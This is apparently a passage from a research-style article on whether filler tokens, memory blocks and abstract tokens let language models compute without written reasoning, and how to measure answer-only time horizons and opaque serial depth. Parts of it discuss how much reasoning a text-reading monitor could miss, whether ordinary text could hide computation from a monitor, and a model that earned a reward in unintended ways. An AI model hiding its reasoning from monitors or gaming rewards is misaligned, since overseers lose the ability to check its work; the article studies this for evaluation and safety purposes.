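Developers often improve a weaker model by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's output. Baherwani and colleagues also tried this, fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on Opus 4.5's output for arithmetic problems. They varied the filler (counting or dots), whether Qwen3-235B had to learn the whole output or only the answer, and whether the data included every problem or only those that Opus 4.5 solved with filler. In every version, Qwen3-235B learned to reproduce the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler.

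A student model can learn a method from another model's chain of thought because the steps are written out. For 7 × 5 × 3, the student sees "35" before "105", and training corrects it if it predicts something else. With filler, Opus 4.5 outputs a count to 100 and then "105". The count is the same for every problem, so the student soon predicts it perfectly and learns nothing more from it. Whatever Opus 4.5 computed during the count stayed in its internal vectors, so the student can learn only from the question and its answer, which any answer key could have supplied.

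### What a proof shows about removing written steps

A model can be trained with written steps that are later removed, so that it learns to answer without them. This is called internalising a chain of thought. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that it works for one task. The input is a row of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of *k* of them, but the learner isn't told which *k*. This is a version of parity, the odd-or-even task. A network of modest depth can represent the solution, but learning it from questions and answers alone is practically impossible when *k* is large. Nearly every wrong guess about the hidden set produces about the same error, so the errors don't indicate which way to change the weights.

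Intermediate products make it learnable. If the eight hidden values are +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, the products of neighbouring pairs are −1, +1, +1, −1. Multiplying these in pairs gives −1 and −1, and multiplying those gives the answer, +1. Training for this case has three stages:

1. The training sequence shows all the intermediate products, and the first layer learns to compute the four pair products.
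2. Blank padding replaces the pair products. The second layer learns to compute the next two products from what the first layer has left at the blank positions.
3. Padding replaces these two as well, and the third layer learns to produce the answer.

At stage *t*, the loss is the squared error over the products that training still shows,

$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{2B} \sum_{m > n_t} \lVert \hat{b}_m - b_m \rVert^2$

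where *B* is the number of examples, $b_m$ is the correct value at position *m* in each of them, $\hat{b}_m$ is the network's prediction, and $n_t$ is the last position that holds an input or padding. Huang and colleagues prove that a network with log₂ *k* layers learns the task in log₂ *k* stages, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with *n*. At the end it answers in one forward pass, with its intermediate results at blank positions.

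The proof relies on a much simplified transformer. Attention depends only on position, a fixed function does the multiplying, and a special mask restricts which level of the calculation each blank position can read from. The network still has to find the hidden values, but the mask already divides the work into levels. The result therefore shows how written steps can teach a network to use blank positions, but it doesn't guarantee the same for language models.

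Whether this works can depend on the order in which training removes the written steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trained small transformers to track a state that changes with each input, such as a running sum modulo 3. About a third of the runs succeeded when training removed the earliest steps first, but every run failed when it removed the last steps first. Huang and colleagues also remove the earliest steps first.

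### Memory blocks

*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) applies a similar idea to word problems. It places "memory blocks" after the question, each made of two new tokens between an opening and a closing marker. The blocks are the same for every question, so they are filler in the strict sense.

In the first stage, each training problem has one block for every step of its written solution, and after each block the model must predict the next step. A mask prevents it from reading the other written steps. Take a two-step solution, 7 × 5 = 35 and then 35 × 3 = 105. After the first block, the model has to write "35 × 3 = 105" although it has never seen 35 in the text, so it must have computed 35 by then. The loss is

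$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t \log p(r_{t+1} \mid x, m_1, \ldots, m_t)$

where *x* is the question, $m_t$ is block *t*, $r_{t+1}$ is the next step, and the final answer counts as the step after the last one. The weights $\lambda_t$ fall from 1 to 0 during training, for the early steps first.

In the second stage, the written steps are gone. Every question has eight blocks, and the model must give the final answer after each of them, with more weight on the later ones:

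$-\sum_{k=1}^{8} \alpha_k \log p(y \mid x, m_1, \ldots, m_k)$

Aichberger and Hochreiter first tried replacing written steps with blocks one after another. The training signal was too weak, because the model could predict each step from the remaining written steps without the blocks.

They trained three small models on 386,000 school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Trained to answer at once | Memory blocks | Trained with chain of thought |
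| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

On a harder set of problems, the middle model scored 5.3%, 10.5% and 11.2% in the same three conditions.

The memory blocks may not account for all of these large gains. The model in the first column never saw a written solution, whereas the one with memory blocks learned from solutions throughout the first stage, so part of the gain could come from better arithmetic that needs no extra positions. Baherwani and colleagues mention an earlier method that reached over 50% on GSM8K without visible reasoning by removing written steps during fine-tuning and putting nothing in their place.

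The middle model's accuracy also stayed at about 43% over a wide range of block numbers and sizes. If that accuracy came mostly from the positions, one would expect fewer blocks to lower it. Some answers changed from one block to the next, more often for the better than for the worse. A direct test would be to train a model on the same written steps and then have it answer with no blocks.

### Abstract tokens

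Ramji and colleagues added 64 meaningless tokens to the model's vocabulary, and the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them before it responds. The model chooses which of these tokens to write, so unlike fixed filler, they can carry results from one forward pass to the next.

At first these tokens are useless, so training begins with a warm-up of three rounds, each with two parts. In the first part, the model is given the question, a written chain of thought, a row of abstract tokens and the answer. Only the abstract tokens can attend to the chain of thought, so the answer can draw on the written reasoning only through them. In the second part, the chain of thought is absent, and the model writes abstract tokens from the question alone. Both parts use the usual loss for predicting the abstract tokens and the answer. Reinforcement learning follows, with another language model scoring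 the responses.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The token counts include the response.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, with written chain of thought | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Fine-tuning with pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Gradual removal of written steps | 88.6% | 169 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
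| Abstract tokens, both | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written chain of thought, with reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

Reinforcement learning reaches 90.8% after the warm-up but only 82.0% without it. This is consistent with the failure of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B, which also had no such preparation. But the abstract tokens themselves may add little, since gradually removing the written steps, with no new tokens, does about as well as the warm-up alone.

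Ramji and colleagues also conclude that pause tokens are ineffective when they first appear in fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the original model on every test. But the original model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, while the fine-tuned model had 128 pauses and then wrote about 14 tokens. A fair comparison would instead be with a model that writes about 14 tokens without pauses.

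These results are also not answer-only, because the model can write any text after the abstract tokens. On problems from AIME, a hard high school math contest, it produced 3,438 tokens on average, of which at most 128 were abstract and the rest were ordinary text.

Ramji and colleagues shuffled the abstract tokens before the model responded, to test whether they form a meaningful sequence. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. The order may carry information, but the drop doesn't prove it, because scrambling a count also lowers DeepSeek V3's accuracy by about ten points, and a count contains no information about the question. Giving the model the abstract tokens from a different problem would be a stricter test.

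### The incentive to train for it

Developers have a financial reason to want models that compute while reading tokens rather than while writing them. A model reads all the tokens in a prompt in one forward pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token it writes, and the chip fetches the model's weights from memory every time. Reading speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates, while writing speed depends mostly on how fast it fetches data. Baherwani and colleagues point out that calculation speed has been improving faster than fetching speed. They expect leading developers to train for hidden computation, though the savings depend on how a company runs its models.

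The Llama model with 1 billion parameters began its answer after 16 milliseconds with memory blocks, the same as with no extra tokens, compared with 420 milliseconds with a written chain of thought. Invisible computation would also be harder for competitors to copy, for the same reason that Qwen3-235B could learn nothing from the filler of Opus 4.5.

Models have so far been less accurate with memory blocks than with a written chain of thought, by 6 points for GPT-2 and by 18 for the largest model that Aichberger and Hochreiter trained. If the gap keeps growing with model size, developers will have little reason to give up written reasoning on hard problems, and the savings from memory blocks will matter mainly for easy questions that a model would otherwise answer at once.

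## Whether answer-only time horizons should be measured with filler or repeats

If developers start to train models for unwritten computation, outsiders will want to know how much a model can work out that way and how fast that is growing. They can't judge this from accuracy alone, because a score of 50% means little unless they know how hard the problems are. An answer-only time horizon expresses the same results in terms of how long the problems take people to solve. The result depends on whether evaluators give the model filler or repeated questions, so they have to decide which to use.

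### From accuracy to minutes

The method comes from METR, a research organisation that studies how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of their tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. They then fitted a curve for each model. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is

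$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$

where *t* is the human solving time, *p*(*t*) is the probability that the model succeeds, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*. When *t* = *h*, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

Kwa and colleagues also found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, which gives a rough value for *b*. The curve reaches 80% when *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. A task five times shorter than the horizon is 2.32 doublings below it, so *b* is about 1.39 / 2.32 = 0.6. With this slope, a model that solves half of all four-minute problems would solve about 65% of two-minute problems and 35% of eight-minute ones. The slope may be different for mathematics without written reasoning, so 0.6 is only an illustration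 here.

Greenblatt applied the method to the competition problems, using Opus 4.5's estimates of how long people would take to solve them instead of timing anyone. With each problem stated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those it had rated at three to four minutes, so its horizon with repetition was in that range. Greenblatt left GPT-3.5, Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5 out of the comparison because measuring models that weak requires problems rated below half a minute. The set has too few of these, and Opus 4.5's ratings probably mean little at that length.

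A constant proportional error in the ratings would not affect the comparison between formats. If Opus 4.5 rated every problem at twice its true time, all horizons would double, and the ratio between the horizons with and without repetition would stay the same. Random errors matter more, because they make the fitted slope of success against rated time too shallow, which makes the gain from repetition look larger than it is. The gain in doublings is the change in log odds divided by the slope, *b*, so a change of 0.24 is 0.3 doublings if *b* is 0.8, but 0.4 if noisy ratings have lowered *b* to 0.6.

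### How much the choice changes

Greenblatt estimates that repetition lengthens the time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of 1.3, in models that can use it. The gain from filler levels off at about the same value in the most capable models. If Opus 4.5's horizon is 3.5 minutes with repetition, it is about 2.7 minutes without it.

The model solves a problem exactly at the plain horizon half the time. Repetition moves the horizon up by 0.4 doublings, so the exponent becomes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the probability of success rises to 56%. For a problem eight times as long, the probability would rise only from 14% to 17%. These figures fit the result for the whole problem set, where repetition raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.2%. That increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.27, as does adding 0.24 to the exponent.

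Multiplying 0.4 by the time a horizon takes to double converts the gain to months of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for agents on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If answer-only horizons grew at that rate, the gain from the choice of format would equal just under three months of progress.

Other choices can change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.3. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on issues from METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. METR later revised its tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. Running the original tasks on different evaluation software changed GPT-4o's estimate from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Repetition has a smaller effect, but it is systematic because it lengthens the horizons of capable models but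 not those of weaker ones.

A factor of 1.3 also may not mean the same for every model. Greenblatt used doublings in the hope that each one represents roughly equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's software tasks with a model in which difficulty for AI need not rise by the same amount with each doubling of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also hardly rises over some range of mathematics problems, a small improvement in accuracy there would produce a large increase in the measured horizon.

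Their analysis suggests a way around this problem. In one version of the model, every AI has its own ability $\alpha$ but all share the same slope $\beta$:

$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$

An evaluator could report the increase in $\alpha$ from repetition (0.24 in the example above) without converting it to minutes. The shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of Nguyen and Fithian's 12 measures. It also makes formats easier to compare, because if the curves with and without repetition had different slopes, repetition could lengthen the 50% horizon by one factor and the 80% horizon by another.

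### Reasons to include filler or repetition

Safety researchers mainly use answer-only horizons to estimate how much reasoning a monitor could miss by reading only the model's text. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists opaque reasoning among the capabilities relevant to its risk assessment. Underestimating this ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, so a test should try to elicit the most reasoning a model can do unseen. Filler and repetition are easy to add and show a monitor none of the model's reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler helped one model meet a second requirement that the question did not state.

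Neither filler nor repeats show the most a model can do. Training with memory blocks raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics by 18 points, three times what filler adds to Opus 4.5's score on competition problems. A horizon measured with filler is therefore a lower bound and should be labelled as one. But it is a better lower bound than a horizon measured without either method, so filler is worth using.

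Supporters of filler and repetition also point out that people rarely give a model only a short question. Prompts contain instructions, documents and earlier messages, so a deployed model already has many extra positions. But filler before the question did not help in the tests by Brauer and colleagues and by Baherwani and colleagues, so a long system prompt or document before the question should not help either, at least not in the way filler after the question does.

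Agents are a more plausible case, because an agent may read something that calls for a decision and then process thousands of tokens of tool output before it acts. None of the filler experiments covers this situation, in which the agent also has to understand the text in between. Even with plain counting, more text does not always help. Opus 4 lost about half of its gain when the count went up to 3,000.

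A model may be able to supply its own filler. Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.5 both became more accurate with filler they wrote themselves, but in both experiments solved examples in the prompt showed them what to write. A monitor would also notice if a model began to count before answering.

Ordinary text that doubled as filler would be harder to notice. Baherwani and colleagues looked for something similar by training Qwen3-235B on pairs of school mathematics questions, with rewards meant to encourage it to work on the second question while writing about the first. The model never did this, and earned the reward in other ways.

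In one version, removing the text about the first question lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the accuracy. The text had served as a cue, and the model had not used it for hidden computation. Qwen3-235B makes little use of filler in general, so the result may not apply to a model such as Opus 4.5.

### Reasons to keep the plain format

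A time horizon measured with filler depends on which filler the evaluator uses. A list of animals reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to zero, while dots slightly raised it.

But the plain format also involves choices that can affect the result. Without filler, the same model solved none of these multiplication problems when the prompt had no solved examples and 90.6% when it had ten. Evaluators who report a plain horizon must also choose how to word the instruction and how to suppress reasoning. Whichever format they use, they should describe it exactly and in full. If they want only one aid, the evidence favours repetition, which Greenblatt found more reliable than filler, especially in weaker models.

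Another objection is that an evaluator who tries many settings and reports the best one will get an inflated score. In Greenblatt's comparison on 907 problems, the measured gain had a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If filler had no effect and someone tried 17 kinds with independent errors of that size, the best would appear to add 2.1 points on average. With a slope of 0.6, that is about 0.14 doublings, a third of the gain Greenblatt reports. The inflation would be smaller if the errors tended to go the same way in every setting.

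The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of problems and measure accuracy on another. Greenblatt used a less strict method, applying the settings chosen on Anthropic's models to all the other models.

Filler and repetition can also make progress look faster, because most older models gain nothing from them. If two models are released 24 months apart and the newer one's plain horizon is three doublings longer, the doubling time is eight months. If repetition lengthens only the newer model's horizon, by 0.4 doublings, the gap grows to 3.4 doublings and the doubling time falls to about seven months.

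Changing the tasks can have the same effect. After METR revised its task set, horizons were shorter for older models and longer for newer ones, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

The faster trend is valid if the aim is to measure what models can do with extra positions, since the older models couldn't use them. But extrapolating it could mislead. On Greenblatt's account, repetition adds about 0.4 doublings once a model is capable enough, and the gain then stays roughly constant. Someone who fitted a straight line across this one-time increase and extended it would expect the faster growth to continue, although nothing in the data suggests that the gain keeps growing. Also plotting the trend without filler or repeats would show where the increase occurs.

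The last objection is that a horizon measured with repetition no longer describes a bare answer. But a model with extra text in its prompt still writes no reasoning, so the result is still answer-only. The plain format is artificial too, since the plain prompts in these studies usually contain five or ten solved problems, which few users would supply. The appropriate format depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that wants to know how well its product answers short questions immediately should use the plain one.

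### Gemini 3 Pro under four reporting rules

An evaluator can report the results in at least four ways: using only the plain format, giving every model the same aid, using the best format for each model as chosen on separate problems, or showing plain and aided figures side by side. Gemini 3 Pro is a useful test of these options because repetition and filler had opposite effects on its arithmetic in Greenblatt's experiments.

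| Reporting rule | Result for Gemini 3 Pro on arithmetic |
| --- | --- |
| Plain format only | 53.2% |
| Question ten times, for every model | 68.3% |
| Count to 100, for every model | 31.8% |
| Best format for each model, chosen on separate problems | about 68% |
| Side by side | 53.2% plain, 68.3% with repetition, 31.8% with filler |

The arithmetic problems have no human solving times, so a horizon can't be calculated from these figures. If a slope of 0.6 applied to them, repetition would roughly double the horizon and counting would cut it to about a third. If one evaluator used repetition for every model and another used counting, their horizons for the same model could then differ almost sixfold. On competition problems they would nearly agree, because repetition and filler both raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by about seven points.

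Reporting only the plain format avoids this disagreement and makes results easy to compare with older ones. But it misses a 15-point gain that requires only copying the question.

Giving every model the same filler may not make the comparison fair, because it doesn't help every model equally. The count to 100 raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic score by 12 points and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by 21. Part of Gemini's loss may come from replies that Greenblatt had to count as wrong because they contained reasoning. If so, a time horizon based on the filler result would partly reflect how he scored those replies.

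An evaluator could choose the format on separate problems by splitting the 600 arithmetic expressions in half. Gemini 3 Pro would answer the first half in the plain format, with repetition and with filler, and the evaluator would score the second half using only the format that did best on the first. The evaluator could then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every expression contributes to the score. Repetition's lead is so large that almost any split would favour it. The plain format needs to be among the candidates because a model that does worse with both repetition and filler would otherwise get a score below its plain one.

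The separate problems used to choose between filler and repetition must be of the same kind as the scored ones. Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly more from filler than from repetition on competition problems. An evaluator who chose filler on that basis and then used a count as the filler on arithmetic problems would have reported 31.8%.

Under this rule, a developer could favor its own model by searching much longer for a good prompt for it than for a competitor's. Everyone should therefore agree on a short list of candidate prompts before testing, such as the plain format, two amounts of repetition and two of filler.

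Reporting the aided and unaided figures side by side is the best of the four options, provided that the format for the aided figure is chosen on separate problems. It requires more runs, and people may quote only the number that suits them, but it shows the size of the gain, which the other options don't. Someone judging what a monitor could miss should use the higher figure, while someone studying progress needs both trends. Reporting both also reveals unexpected drops, such as Gemini 3 Pro's with filler. The evaluator should then check for disqualified or badly formatted answers before concluding anything about the model's ability.

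### A measure that fixed filler leaves unchanged

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations, each on at most two numbers, between one readable token and the next. It depends on the model's architecture rather than on test results, so it doesn't require choosing a prompt.

The full definition considers every circuit, up to a size limit, that computes the same function as the network, and uses the one whose longest path is shortest. The size limit rules out a giant table of all possible inputs and outputs, which could be shallower than the natural circuit of a network with very long opaque computations. Finding the best circuit is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one circuit and count its depth, which gives an upper bound.

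In one worked example, a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum four numbers, and an activation function, for a depth of 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

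Extra tokens raise the bound for a large network only slightly. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the bound is 11,662 at the longest prompt the model accepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate depth at that maximum length when they compare models, so filler within the limit doesn't change their figure. Filler that the model writes doesn't add depth either, because every token it writes counts as readable, and the chain ends at any readable token.

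Redwood Research published a version that sets out more precisely what counts as readable. The model must produce text, and its tokens must have got their meaning from pretraining on material that people can understand, such as prose or code. Developers must not have changed the model so that the tokens become a code for its internal vectors. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the written reasoning harder to follow. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

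$L \times (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17)$

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of dimensions in the residual stream, *T* is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 dimensions and room for 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Stating the question five times within that length leaves the depth at 5,160.

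The abstract tokens of Ramji and colleagues increase the depth. Developers add these tokens to the vocabulary after pretraining, so they don't count as readable under Redwood's definition, and the chain of operations continues through them. A model that writes 100 of them before its answer has roughly 100 times the depth of a single forward pass.

Developers can calculate this measure before they train a model, and nobody can inflate it by searching for a better prompt. None of the open-weight models that reason in text exceeds 17,000 on Redwood's version. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers. Redwood considers this a flaw in the definition, because the extra depth comes from long chains of operations that do very little computation.

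Depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take, but it doesn't measure how well the model uses them. Opus 4.5 has the same depth whether a problem appears once or five times, yet it solves more of the competition problems when they are repeated. Redwood therefore recommends tracking depth alongside tests of answer-only ability. If horizons lengthen while depth stays the same, models have learned to do more with the layers they have. If depth also rises, for example because a developer runs the same layers several times, models may also solve problems that they couldn't solve before with any amount of filler.
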